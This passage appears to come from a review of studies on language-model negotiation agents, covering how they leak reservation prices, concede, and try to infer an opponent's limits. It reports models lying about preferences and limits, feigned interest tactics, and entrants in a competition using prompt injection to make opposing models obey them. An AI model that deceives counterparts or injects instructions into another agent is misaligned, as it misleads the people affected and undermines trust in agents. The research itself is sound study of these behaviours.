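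The results are GPT-4o's predictions of how firms and customers would behave, made without any actual bargaining or customer choices. Engel considers these predictions enough to justify legal attention but not conclusive. They don't show that an agent with a private limit would reveal it by its choice from a menu.

### How an order size reveals demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a seller agent and a buyer agent negotiate over two terms, the number of units the buyer will order and the total payment. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60 in the buyer's shop. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

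Liang and Xu tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The whole study covers 9,840 negotiations. Its benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and each side updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as offers arrive.

Anyone who knows the buyer's demand can work out the most the buyer can pay. If demand averages 80, the buyer could pay up to about $4,560 for 80 units without expecting a loss, but if it averages 40, the buyer could pay no more than $2,400, which is what the units cost to make.

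The order size is hard to fake for the same reason. If a low-demand buyer orders 80 units, there is no gain left to share. If a high-demand buyer pretends to have low demand and orders 40, the shared gain falls from about $2,160 to $1,200. The high-demand buyer can still profit from pretending if the seller would otherwise take nearly all of the gain.

A seller free to offer a menu of contracts could learn a buyer's demand from the contract it chooses. Suppose the seller offers 40 units for $2,150 or 80 units for $4,250. The low-demand buyer takes 40 units and makes about $10, since 80 would bring a large loss. The high-demand buyer takes 80 units because it makes about $310 on them, compared with $250 on 40. The seller has to leave the high-demand buyer at least about $250, because that buyer could always take the small contract.

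When buyers made the opening offer, they revealed their demand almost at once. High-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6. The correlation between opening and final terms was 0.911 for quantity and 0.862 for payment. These correlations appear to pool both kinds of buyer. If so, the wide gap between the two groups would produce a high correlation even if an opening offer predicted little within each group.

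The openings fit the equilibrium, in which buyers who move first also reveal their type, so revealing it isn't necessarily a mistake. Some buyers tried to hide their type. Liang and Xu classified the strategy in each turn and found high-demand buyers imitating low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers imitating high-demand ones. But the high-demand buyers didn't do this more often when the equilibrium gave them more reason to.

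Sellers were poor at screening. In the benchmark, a seller who moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer replies with a counteroffer. The models instead opened at an average of 60.5 units, close to the midpoint between 40 and 80, which suits neither buyer. Agreement took an average of 2.98 rounds across all the core negotiations, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. The buyer's demand explained very little of how the two sides divided the surplus, so there is no clear sign that sellers took a larger share from buyers whose demand they could recognise.

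The experiment also bears on whether an agent might overvalue an extra. Weaker models often misjudged what a package was worth. One side accepted an expected loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o mini's core negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. The other seven models, which all reason before they answer, did this rarely or never. In 109 of the 138 such mistakes, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. A seller only had to compare the payment with its cost, while a buyer had to calculate the expected revenue from an uncertain number of sales. The prompt gave the agents all the figures they needed for this, but an agent offered early collection or a mouse usually has no such figures, so it may overvalue the extra even if its arithmetic is good.

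Quantity matters a great deal to both sides, unlike a low-value extra. The experiment shows that a language-model buyer's choice of a second term can reveal its reservation price when both depend on the same private fact. An extra of little value gives the agent much less reason to respond truthfully.

### Pretending to care about an issue

The person offering an extra can also lie about how much of a burden it is. Suppose the laptop buyer and the seller both want collection this evening. The buyer says this evening is inconvenient but possible for $30 off. If the seller agrees, the buyer gets $30 off for something they wanted anyway, and learns that the seller's price could still fall by $30.

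O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied this tactic in a laboratory simulation. Participants used it in 28% of their negotiations, and it led to favourable outcomes for them. Some misstated what they wanted, while others kept quiet when the other side happened to offer it. Participants used the tactic less often when both sides realised their interests matched.

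The woman in the fruit example can do something similar. She says she likes all fruit equally, takes the three apples and leaves the man the three oranges. He gets $15 worth of fruit and thinks she does too, but she gets $30 worth. Gratch and colleagues call this a fixed-pie lie, because it fits people's usual assumption that the other side wants what they want.

In one test, 75 people recruited online read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit and said whether they would accept the final offer, which was always the same. When the opponent lied about its preferences, 88% accepted, compared with 58% when it was honest and 56% when it disclosed nothing. So for people too, accepting an offer depends on more than what the offer is worth to them. The participants only imagined the negotiation, and the opponent followed a script.

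Gratch and colleagues also suggest exposing the lie by proposing the reverse. The man offers to take the apples and leave her the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she wouldn't mind. The laptop agent could likewise propose collection on Saturday at the original price. A buyer who found this evening inconvenient should welcome that, but one who was pretending has a reason to object.

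Researchers also have not tested whether language models feign interest in this way or fall for it. Models do lie in negotiations over several issues, though often less than when only the price is open. In *PieArena* (2026), a test of models in realistic negotiation scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% with several issues and 50.4% with one, and o4-mini's was 6.4% and 46.8%. These figures cover all kinds of lies, not just feigned interest. Models may also be easy targets for unequal trades. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that they often concede what the other side values without consistently securing their own top priorities.

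## Tournaments between models: how well agents keep to their limits

Four large simulations from 2025 and 2026 provide some rates for how often models give something away in negotiations, which a single transcript cannot show. The simulations measure how agents perform in ordinary bargaining, so any conclusion about how they respond to probing is an inference.

### Fifteen thousand negotiations

In April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues published a tournament between five models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against all five, including a copy of itself. Every pairing bargained over the same 600 product listings, with at most ten rounds per listing. For 400 listings, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so some price would profit both sides. For the other 200, it was below the seller's, so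 the only sensible result was no deal.

Where a profitable price existed, no model broke its own limit in more than 0.7% of negotiations in either role. The prompt probably helped, since it included an instruction to recall the limit and calculate the gain before committing to anything.

When no profitable price existed, buyers still kept to their limits, but some sellers sold below their floors. The last two columns of the table show the number of those sales, calculated from the published percentages. The other columns cover the 400 listings where a profitable price did exist.

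| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deals closed as seller | Sales below floor (in 1,000 negotiations) | Of these, sales to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 23 | 23 |
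| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 19 | 19 |

o3 was the buyer in 50 of the 55 sales below the floor. GPT-4.1 broke its floor in 23 of its 200 negotiations with o3 and in none of its 800 with the other buyers. Someone who had tested the GPT-4.1 seller only against those other buyers would have thought its floor was safe.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute these failures to o3's aggressive anchoring, but as a buyer o3 opened much like the others. Its first offer averaged 39% below the asking price, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no seller went below its floor for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These averages cover only the listings where a deal made sense, so o3 may have opened differently in the rest. Something else about o3, perhaps its messages, probably led sellers below their floors, but the tournament wasn't designed to identify it.

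### The buyer that conceded fastest

As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash got the smallest share of the surplus and made the fewest deals. On the laptop, where the buyer's limit is $900 and the seller's is $600, its average share would mean paying $827, compared with $758 for o3. Bergemann and colleagues describe its approach as cautious and accommodating. They argue that by conceding quickly, a buyer reveals how much it is willing to pay, so the seller doesn't have to work to find out.

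A buyer's concession rate is the share of the gap between its current offer and its limit that it closes each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 67% on average, and the other four buyers closed between 47% and 53%. Suppose a laptop buyer has a limit of $900 and opens at $500. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate, its next two offers would be $768 and $856. At o3's rate of 47%, they would be $688 and $788.

If the rate stayed constant, a seller who had seen three offers could extend either series and arrive at $900. The slower buyer is still better off, because it has committed to $788 instead of $856 and the seller has to extrapolate further. Real agents are less regular, and an average rate doesn't show how regular they were.

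The explanation also has gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened further below the asking price than two of the other buyers, so its opening offers weren't timid. The concession rate covers only completed deals, so it can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to complete so many. As sellers, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than the other models, yet o3 got the best results. It had opened at about three times its floor, which for the laptop would be an asking price of $1,824, while the others opened at about twice theirs. Fast concessions may therefore do little harm to a seller that starts high enough. With only five models, these are loose associations, and nobody measured what the opponents inferred from the concessions.

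### Overspent budgets and sales at a loss

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave their agents simpler instructions and found more frequent violations. They tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, on 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which was its floor, and only the buyer knew its budget. The buyer spoke first, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

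Buyers using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, agreed to pay more than their budget in 11.8% of negotiations. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-3.5 and below 5% for the other seven models, with GPT-4o mini lowest at 0.4%. The rate of sales below cost was 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8% for GPT-3.5 and about 2% or less for the rest.

The averages understate how often agents break their limits in difficult cases. Buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. Most sellers sold at a loss more often when the buyer's budget was below the wholesale cost, which meant no price could suit both sides. In those negotiations, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time. o4-mini occasionally did too, though it never sold below cost otherwise. A buyer that insists it can't pay more seems able to push some sellers below their floors, as o3 did in the tournament.

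The study's figures don't account for extras such as warranties, gifts and accessories. GPT-4o extracted the price from each of the seller's messages and was instructed to ignore these extras. In one example from the instructions, a seller offers $22,900 with a $3,000 warranty included, which counts as $22,900. A seller that gave away such a warranty while charging just over cost could lose money without the loss appearing in the figures.

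The study includes a fairly direct case of buyers paying more because they disclosed their limits. When budgets were well above the retail price, the four weakest models sometimes paid more than retail. In a sample of these conversations, Zhu and colleagues often found that the seller asked about the budget early on, the buyer stated it, the seller raised the price towards that figure, and the buyer accepted. They don't report how often buyers disclosed their budgets. It is also unclear whether the buyers were disobeying instructions, because the line against revealing the budget unless necessary appears in one version of the prompt in the paper but not in the longer version in the appendix.

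### When a larger budget changes the bargaining

Unlike the house-sale experiment, the consumer study varied the buyers' limits. Zhu and colleagues gave each buyer model five different budgets for the same product and found that larger budgets went with smaller discounts. The average discounts at the largest and smallest budgets differed by nearly nine percentage points. Buyers with large budgets tended to accept a price as soon as it fell within the budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible.

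For anyone trying to keep a limit secret, whether an agent bargains differently depending on its limit matters more than whether it overspends. An opponent can't see the limit, but it can see how the agent bargains. If a buyer's agent bargains the same way with a limit of $900 as with $1,200, a seller can't tell from watching it which limit it has. If it gives in sooner with $1,200, each early concession is some evidence of the higher limit, even if the agent never mentions a figure. Telling the agent to keep its budget secret wouldn't solve this, because the seller can still learn from its concessions.

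An agent that accepts the first price within its budget would also be very easy to probe. Suppose the laptop buyer's agent does this, with its limit of $900, and the seller starts at $1,000. A seller who cuts the price by $30 at a time gets $880, while one who cuts it by $15 gets $895. Smaller steps locate the limit more precisely and bring in more money, and the seller doesn't have to estimate the limit first.

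However, part of the trend that Zhu and colleagues found is simple arithmetic. One product in their data is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. For that car, the five budgets would be:

| Budget level | Amount | Smallest discount that fits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of retail | $32,394 | none |
| Retail | $26,995 | none |
| Halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,296 | 10% |
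| Wholesale | $21,596 | 20% |
| 80% of wholesale | $17,277 | 36% |

A buyer with the wholesale budget has to get at least 20% off or walk away. The average discount on completed deals would therefore rise as budgets fell, even if every agent behaved the same way at every budget.

The top two rows avoid this problem because both budgets allow any price up to retail. The real limit is also the same in both, since the car is available elsewhere at retail. An agent that bargains less hard with the larger budget is therefore leaking information without any benefit. Zhu and colleagues report early settlement particularly for budgets at or above retail, which is consistent with this, but they don't separately test the difference between those two levels.

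It is reasonable for an agent's behavior to depend partly on its limit. If a seller asks $850 for the laptop, a buyer who holds out risks losing a gain of $350 if its limit is $1,200, but only $10 if its limit is $860. A careful bargainer would therefore be more willing to hold out with the lower limit. Even a very good agent may reveal something about its limit this way, and making it behave the same regardless of the limit would mean losing some good deals or paying more for some goods.

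The April 2026 tournament also compared agents with higher and lower limits, but those results are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 17% in the fifth of negotiations with the lowest buyer limits to 30% in the fifth with the highest, while o3's share stayed between 44% and 50%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's steadiness to its skill in scaling offers to the item's value. But higher limits mostly came with more expensive items, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the item.

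Four of the five models, as sellers, asked on average for 1.97 to 2.14 times their floor. If a model always asked for twice its floor, a buyer could find the floor by halving the asking price. If the model instead based its asking price on past market prices, which both sides could look up, the buyer would learn nothing new. The average ratios are compatible with either explanation, because the experimenters had also drawn the floors from a range based on past prices.

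### Misleading messages and revealing offers

Agents can be quite guarded in what they say about their limits and still reveal them. In their grocery experiment, published in May 2026, Miceli-Barone and colleagues also measured how honest and credulous the agents were. Each of the five models bargained with a copy of itself 320 times. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds, and in each round both agents submitted an offer and a message at the same time. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two offers.

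GPT-5.2 then rated how honest the agents were about their own limits, from 0 for an outright lie to 4 for helping the other side against the agent's own interest. An agent that kept quiet about its limit would score 2. Agents that knew both limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they were usually misleading, and few of them could have openly disclosed their limits.

The agents on the other side, which knew only a range for the opponent's limit, scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. When neither side knew the other's limit, four of the five models scored below 2 in both roles. The uninformed agents may have been more trusting because they knew the other side had better information, but nobody tested that.

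Uninformed agents didn't seem to lose much by being trusting. Informed sellers, like informed buyers, got less than half of the surplus with all five models. This contradicts Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who say the prices arise because informed agents are deceptive and uninformed ones are credulous and make concessions against their own interest.

Two of the sample conversations show how an agent can reveal its limit anyway. In one, a Claude Opus 4.7 buyer with a limit of $2.64 for a loaf of bread tells the seller, "I can grab a loaf at the market for under $2.65". The prompt had described the limit as the price at which the buyer could always buy elsewhere, so when the buyer cited that alternative to put pressure on the seller, it revealed its limit almost exactly. GPT-5.2 still gave the buyer a 2, the score for withholding information.

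The bread sold for $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the surplus. The remark about the market probably wasn't the reason, because the seller was already aiming for $2.30 to $2.50 in its private notes for that round, which it wrote before it could have seen the buyer's message.

The other conversation is about a 5 kg bag of salt, with the smaller Qwen3-8B on both sides. The buyer's message only asks for a fair price, but the attached offer is $6.17, exactly the buyer's limit. The seller asked for $5.50 at the same moment, so they traded at about $5.84. If the seller had seen the offer first, it could have taken the full $6.17. The buyer's honesty score was also 2, so a score based on what an agent claims can fail to reflect a disclosure made through its offer.

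### Friendly agents

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) compared instructions rather than models in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They ran a competition at MIT in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, and each negotiated with all the others. The scenarios were a chair sale, a tenancy and a job offer. The preprint reports about 120,000 negotiations, and the published account more than 180,000.

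GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and understanding of the other side's needs. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often, and their opponents rated the experience more highly. But warmer agents claimed less of the value when they reached a deal, while agents with more dominant prompts claimed more.

A warm agent can earn more for its principal overall while taking less from each deal, if it closes enough extra deals. For example, if a warm laptop agent sells in 95 of 100 negotiations at $700 and a colder one sells in 60 of 100 at $750, the warm agent earns an average of $95 above the $600 floor per negotiation and the colder one earns $90. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade across several issues, warm agents earned more points overall because far fewer of their negotiations broke down.

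These results don't measure whether warm agents reveal their limits. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a greater willingness to share information as one benefit of warmth between people, but that willingness could make an agent with a secret floor lose money. Entrants also chose how warm to make their prompts, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways. Some entrants used prompt injection, writing messages meant to make the opposing model follow the sender's instructions instead of its principal's.

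### Agreeableness or lack of skill

These failures have two plausible explanations. Bergemann and colleagues blame training that rewards models for being fluent and agreeable. If they are right, even more capable agents will keep giving way as long as developers train them to be pleasant. Zhu and colleagues point to weak numerical reasoning and occasional failures to follow instructions, problems that should diminish as models improve.

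The evidence on outright limit-breaking supports the second explanation. The highest rates in the consumer study came from its weakest models. Before any extra training, sellers using the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 sold below their floors in 4% of negotiations where no deal made sense, while the 14-billion-parameter version did so in at most 0.25%. Zhu and colleagues also found that better negotiators made fewer errors of all kinds, with a correlation of −0.67 across only six models. One exception was o3, the best negotiator in their study, which overspent its budget in 2.7% of negotiations, several times as often as GPT-4o mini.

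Getting a good price is less clearly something that improves with the model. In the consumer study, larger versions of Qwen2.5 did get better prices in both roles. But the two sizes of Qwen3 got almost the same share of the surplus as buyers against GPT-4.1, 22% for the smaller and 23% for the larger. In the grocery experiment, sellers that knew both limits kept only 28% of the surplus with Claude Opus 4.7 and 42% with Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. (Each model was playing against itself, so Opus 4.7 also faced a stronger opponent.)

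Agreeableness doesn't fully explain the poor prices either. The grocery sellers were evasive and often misleading, yet they still gave up most of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Flash was accommodating as a buyer but did reasonably well as a seller, so its weakness seems to depend on the role. The MIT competition shows that instructions alone can change how much an agent using the same model claims. Part of the problem is therefore how agents are told to behave, which a better model wouldn't necessarily fix.

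None of these experiments compared how much older and newer models reveal their reservation prices through their behaviour. A more capable agent should be less likely to accept the first price within its budget. But it might also be better at adjusting its bargaining to its own limit, and an opponent could learn about the limit from that adjustment.

Opponents will have access to better models too, and the consumer study suggests that sellers lose more than buyers from a mismatch. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as their strong model and compared 39 cases that every pairing had completed. Compared with a match between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, the price rose by 1% to 2% when the buyer used a weaker model and fell by 7% to 14% when the seller did. The average payments were over $1 million, so expensive property dominates these percentages, and the gap for a laptop could be quite different.

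## Models as the attacking side: inferring a limit and using it

An attacker has to estimate the other side's limit from its replies and then use the estimate to get a better price. A language model could be good at only one of these. The informed buyers in the grocery experiment didn't need to estimate the seller's limit, but they still got only about a third of the surplus.

### A counterpart with a known limit

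When two models bargain, nobody can calculate how well either could have done, because nobody knows exactly how the other would have responded. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this by replacing the opponent with a program. Their test, TERMS-Bench, gives the program a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A fixed rule with some randomness chooses its prices and acceptances, and GPT-5.2 only puts those decisions into words. The tested model sees the prices and messages, and in each round it reports its estimates of the hidden facts.

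The pricing rule should suit a buyer trying to find a seller's floor. In each round, the simulated seller lowers its price by a fraction of the gap between that price and its floor, plus or minus some noise. If the fraction were one half and there were no noise, its cuts would halve each time, like those in the earlier laptop calculation. The fraction depends on the seller's urgency and stance. Unlike most people's concessions, it also shrinks when the buyer concedes more.

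Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. The first two columns of figures cover the 1,200 negotiations in which a profitable price existed. The table shows seven of the models and one simple program that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer.

| Agent | Deals closed | Share of surplus | Error in beliefs | Surplus compared with reference player |
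|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0.222 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 0.218 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 0.271 | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 0.228 | 67% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60% | 0.212 | 66% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0.251 | 22% |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 39% | – | 43% |

Every model except GPT-4o mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their shares of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. More accurate beliefs don't explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate beliefs of the thirteen models, yet it got more of the surplus than Grok 4.20, which had the most accurate, and more than three times as much as GPT-4o mini.

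The belief score is a poor guide to how well a model estimated the limit, because it averages errors about the limit, urgency and stance, and the stance errors dominate. Still, probing should improve an attacker's estimate with each reply, but the strong models' combined error stayed flat or rose over ten rounds.

Opening style seems to matter more. GLM-5.1 anchored strongly and got the largest share of the surplus in completed deals. Doubao compromised quickly, and only GPT-4o mini got a smaller share.

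Zhang and colleagues also ran two versions of the simple program that conceded more cautiously. One that gave up 1% of the remaining distance per offer got 27% of the surplus, and one that gave up 10% got 29%, compared with 39% for the version in the table. Very small concessions therefore didn't win a larger share by themselves, even against a counterpart that responds badly to large ones. The programs follow a schedule and don't estimate anything from the replies, so these runs don't test probing.

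Informative messages didn't help the models either. Some simulated counterparts used wording that reflected their stance, while otherwise similar ones stayed noncommittal. All thirteen models got 1 to 6 percentage points less of the surplus when the wording reflected the counterpart's stance. Zhang and colleagues think the models conceded too much to friendly counterparts and handled pressure badly. In a variant with real Amazon products and prices, the gap shrank for all eleven models tested, perhaps because the public product price gave them a firmer reference point.

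### Where the missing surplus goes

The reference player in the table is a program given the counterpart's rule and the probability of each set of hidden facts, but not which set it faces. After each reply, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected gain, calculated by working backwards from the final round. It is the best player only against this simulated counterpart, so a model that falls short of it doesn't necessarily negotiate worse than a person.

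To find out why a model fell short, Zhang and colleagues had it play the same negotiations with more information. In one version, the prompt included the probabilities that a perfect statistician would assign to the hidden facts after each reply. In the other, it included the hidden facts themselves. If U is the average gain, the gap divides into three parts:

U(reference) − U(unaided) = [U(probabilities) − U(unaided)] + [U(facts) − U(probabilities)] + [U(reference) − U(facts)]

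The first bracket is the loss from poor inference, and the second is the loss from uncertainty that remains after good inference. The last, which Zhang and colleagues call control, is the loss from using full information badly.

Suppose a laptop buyer gains $150 unaided, $155 when given the probabilities and $210 when given the facts, while the reference player gains $220. Poor inference accounts for $5 of the $70 gap, uncertainty for $55 and poor control for $10.

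For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed 1% of the gap and the facts closed another 130%, so the fully informed model beat the reference player. The figures for Grok 4.20 were 18% and 82%. For Claude Opus 4.6, inference accounted for 18% of the gap, uncertainty for 53% and control for 29%. GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with the probabilities, and control accounted for 98% of its gap, so it could make little use of even complete information.

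The stronger models could therefore profit from the hidden facts once they had them, but a better estimate helped them much less. Perhaps the replies contain too little information for even a perfect estimate to be worth much. Or perhaps models use a definite figure better than a list of probabilities. Either way, an attacker using one of these models would probably gain more from an agent that blurts out its floor than from a careful analysis of its offers. (The facts included urgency and stance as well as the limit, so the experiment doesn't show what the limit alone was worth.)

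### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues tested a different kind of information, a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and found little sign that agents could use it. The list was included in an agent's prompt in some conditions. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, warranty and interior. Both sides used Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

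Each condition had 100 negotiations. A result of 0 is the agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When the seller was told the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller apparently did worse. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a gain, even though a seller with this knowledge should be able to demand something in return for meeting those priorities. Informing only the buyer made almost no difference to either side.

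The agents understood the information. Both sides wrote out their reasoning before each offer, and the researchers used a language model to extract what each agent believed about the other. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers' beliefs about the seller's priorities were more than 70% accurate.

The agents ran into difficulty when they made offers. Suppose the seller believes that the buyer wants a good warranty and adds an extended one. Cosentino and colleagues count this as a concession to the buyer, then check whether the same offer improves the terms that matter most to the seller, such as the price. On average, offers containing a concession did little or nothing to improve the terms that mattered most to the agent making them, and often made those terms worse. When only one side was informed, that side tended to gain less from its concessions than the other did. Sellers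 also gave up their preferred car model or interior without getting a noticeably higher price.

Telling the agents to plan their trades didn't solve the problem. In a further experiment, each agent had to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Among informed pairs, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the agreements were no more efficient.

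In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was closely related to the first price proposed and only weakly related to how much either agent cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but they didn't assign the opening prices at random, so something else may have influenced both the opening and final prices.

These agents knew the other side's priorities but not its limit. Using priorities well means coordinating several terms at once, which is harder than using a known limit, such as a laptop seller's $600 floor. The car experiment is therefore better evidence about how models exploit extras and trades than about how they exploit a known floor.

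### A buyer trained on price

Training can make a model much better at getting a low price. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and had it bargain as a buyer over hundreds of Amazon products. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score for a completed deal was

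R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, C is the seller's cost and P is the price. On the laptop, a price of $750 would score 0.5 and a price of $610 would score 0.97. Walking away scored 0, and offering more than the budget or breaking the required format scored −1. In some negotiations the cost was above the budget, so any deal had a negative score and the buyer did best to leave.

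The seller was another copy of the same model, and the surrounding program intercepted any message in which it tried to sell below its cost. Without this check, the buyer could have learned to talk sellers into selling at a loss, as o3 did in the tournament, instead of bargaining within the zone of possible agreement.

The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases over 60 training steps:

- In steps 0 to 12, it learned to open far below its budget. Before training it had opened close to it.
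- In steps 12 to 20, its openings were so low that sellers often refused to deal, and the conversations dragged on.
- In steps 20 to 30, it raised its openings slightly and closed more deals.
- In steps 30 to 60, its openings fell again, but this time it still closed about 90% of the possible deals.

On 128 new products, the trained buyer got 84% of the surplus in completed deals, compared with 24% before training and 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. For the laptop, those shares would mean prices of $648, $828 and $769. The average scores in the next table also account for failed negotiations and penalties. Three of the sellers had instructions to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer.

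| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 buyer | Buyer before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.27 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 or 0.23 | −0.16 |
| Stubborn | 0.12 | 0.00 or 0.03 | −0.37 |

(Liu and colleagues report two different scores for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and stubborn sellers. The trained buyer is well ahead on either.)

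The trained buyer's score fell by almost half against the GPT-5.4 seller, which it had never met in training. The GPT-5.4 buyer's score fell by slightly more in proportion, so GPT-5.4 seems to be a harder seller for everyone. The trained buyer's drop therefore doesn't mean that it had only learned the habits of its training partner. It also closed only 75% of these deals, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. Liu and colleagues give the trained buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals as 41%, the same as its score. If the score counted failed negotiations as zero, the share in completed deals must have been closer to 54%.

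### Low openings or gradual probing

One printed negotiation, over a cologne listed at $70, gives some idea of what the buyer had learned. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then told the seller that its maximum was $56 and paid that amount, gaining nothing from the deal.

After training, the buyer opened at $10, and the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, and the seller asked for $35. The buyer then offered $30, called this its best offer, and got the cologne at that price, with 79% of the surplus.

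The buyer did some probing, and in its private reasoning it described its first two offers as tests of the seller's flexibility. But it raised its offer only twice, by $15 and then $5, and never found the seller's floor. The seller had noted privately that $25 was above its cost, but refused it in the hope of more. The buyer believed the seller's claim that $30 was its minimum, and though it considered trying $28, it offered $30 instead. Its most effective move was a very low opening offer, which the seller answered with a price less than half the list price.

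The wider results also suggest that the training mainly taught aggressive openings. The clearest change Liu and colleagues measured was a lower first offer, but they didn't measure the size of later concessions or the accuracy of the buyer's estimates. The buyer could send at most six messages, which left little room for many small raises. It may also have learned from hundreds of products how far below the list price sellers' costs usually are, which would let it open well without learning anything about the particular seller.

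Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement in the last phase to better persuasion, because the buyer kept closing deals even with lower opening offers. That is plausible, but they report no test with the messages removed, so the pattern of offers might explain much of the improvement.

### Programs that eliminate possibilities

A purpose-built program can make much more systematic inferences than these models did. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such programs with people and language models in a three-player game of trading coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing swaps, nine per game, and the others could accept or refuse.

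The program starts with every possible set of private values and discards those that don't fit what the players do. If it offers one green chip, worth 50 cents, for one blue chip and another player is willing, a blue chip must be worth less than 50 cents to that player. If it then offers two green chips for five blue and the player refuses, a blue chip must be worth at least 20 cents to them. The program chooses each proposal by weighing its own gain against the chance that someone will accept, not to gather information, but each answer still narrows the range of possible values.

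Groups of these programs achieved 74% to 80% of the greatest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% and GPT-4o 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45% across the versions. The programs usually asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused. People tended to propose equal numbers of chips. The language models made generous proposals, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and more often proposed trades that would have left them worse off.

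Qian and colleagues never put such a program in the same group as a language model, so their results don't show how well it would do against one. The percentages measure the combined gains of all three players. They show that the programs traded efficiently with each other, but not that one could take more from an opponent. Both language models also date from 2024.

The programs also had predictable opponents. Each program assumes that the others will accept any trade that profits them, and the other programs did, but language models often refuse such trades. If a laptop agent with a $600 floor refuses $620 in the hope of more, a program using this rule would permanently rule out every floor below $620, including the true one. A version for use against language models would have to allow for bluffing, for example by treating low floors as less likely after a refusal instead of impossible.

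### The attacker to expect

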